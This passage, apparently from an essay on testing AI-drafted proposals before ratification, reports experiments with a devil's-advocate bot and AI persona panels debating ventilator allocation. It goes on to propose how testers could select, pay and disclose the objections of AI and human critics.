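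In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers introduced it, compared with 15.4 in groups without it. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference. So a simple prompt can widen a discussion a little, and testers could use a similar bot to show critics which subjects they have not covered.

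The bot didn't make people feel better represented, and in the second experiment, three of the four groups of participants who had it rated the discussion as less representative than those without it. People may notice when the bot raises an argument that nobody in the room holds. The bot can also raise only what is on its list, so the choice of experts limits what it can add. If the researchers had consulted only hospital managers, the bot might never have mentioned what frightened patients want from a doctor.

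The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* shows how a panel's membership can change its arguments. In this experiment, six AI personas debated how a hospital should allocate scarce ventilators. They included an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. A second panel kept four of the six but replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a legal specialist and a Kantian, who reasons from moral duties.

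Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two, but the reasons and alliances changed. The policy ranks patients by their chance of survival and breaks ties with a lottery that slightly favours deprived areas and health workers. In the first panel, the nurse and the consequentialist wanted doctors to be able to move a ventilator to a patient with a better chance. In the second, the legal specialist argued that this could be unlawful, and the nurse and the consequentialist switched to the winning policy. The virtue ethicist supported that policy in the first panel but voted against it in the second.

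Each panel debated only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The same six personas might argue differently a second time. The personas also sometimes cited studies that do not exist. Even so, the example is another reason to record why ratifiers vote the way they do. A proposal may pass with two different panels of critics while its support depends on a legal argument that only one panel raised. The institute also warns that if a panel leaves out a group, such as indigenous patients, certain injustices may never come up.

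### A workable selection

Testers can start with AI critics from several developers, none of which would profit from approval. At least one critic should be a different kind of model from the proposer, as long as it finds flaws that ratifiers miss. The testers, not the proposer, should write and publish the critics' instructions. A rival company may gain if the proposal fails, so its model's claims need the same fact-checks as any others.

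The testers should also recruit people whom the proposal would harm. For the clause about lonely users, these might include people who gave up their friends for a chatbot, and the volunteer who runs the widower's card game. The volunteer may know that members usually stop coming in winter and return only if someone calls them. An AI critic might not think of that, and ratifiers have little reason to suspect the volunteer of playing a role. The testers should pay these critics for their time and let them choose their own writing help, since a helper supplied by the company could remove the objection the company likes least.

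Critics also need a reason to look for flaws that others miss. Testers can pay each critic a fixed fee and add a bonus for objections that ratifiers later judge important. Testers should ask for these judgements only after the fact-checks and the delayed vote. They should not pay for reversals, because that would reward critics for misleading people. If several critics raise the same objection, they can split the bonus. With a bonus of £1,000, eight critics who notice an obvious contradiction receive £125 each, while the only critic to mention the card game receives the full amount.

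Most ratifiers may undervalue an objection that concerns only a few people. The testers can therefore let people in the affected group award some of the bonuses. The money should come from a fund that the proposer's developer can't withdraw, or critics may avoid objections that would lose them their next job.

Ratifiers can't read every objection, so the testers have to choose which ones to show them. Each critic should submit a complete list of objections before the selection begins. The testers should then publish the objections they left out, with the reason for each omission and the name of the person who decided on it. If an objection could help someone cause harm, the testers can publish a summary instead and let an outside reviewer read the original.

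The testers can use this record to check the selection. One group of new ratifiers reads the selected objections, and another reads an equally long set of omitted ones, fact-checked the same way. If approval falls by 12 points in the first group and 25 in the second, the omitted objections mattered more to ratifiers than the selected ones. The testers should then select objections again and repeat the test with people who have read neither set.
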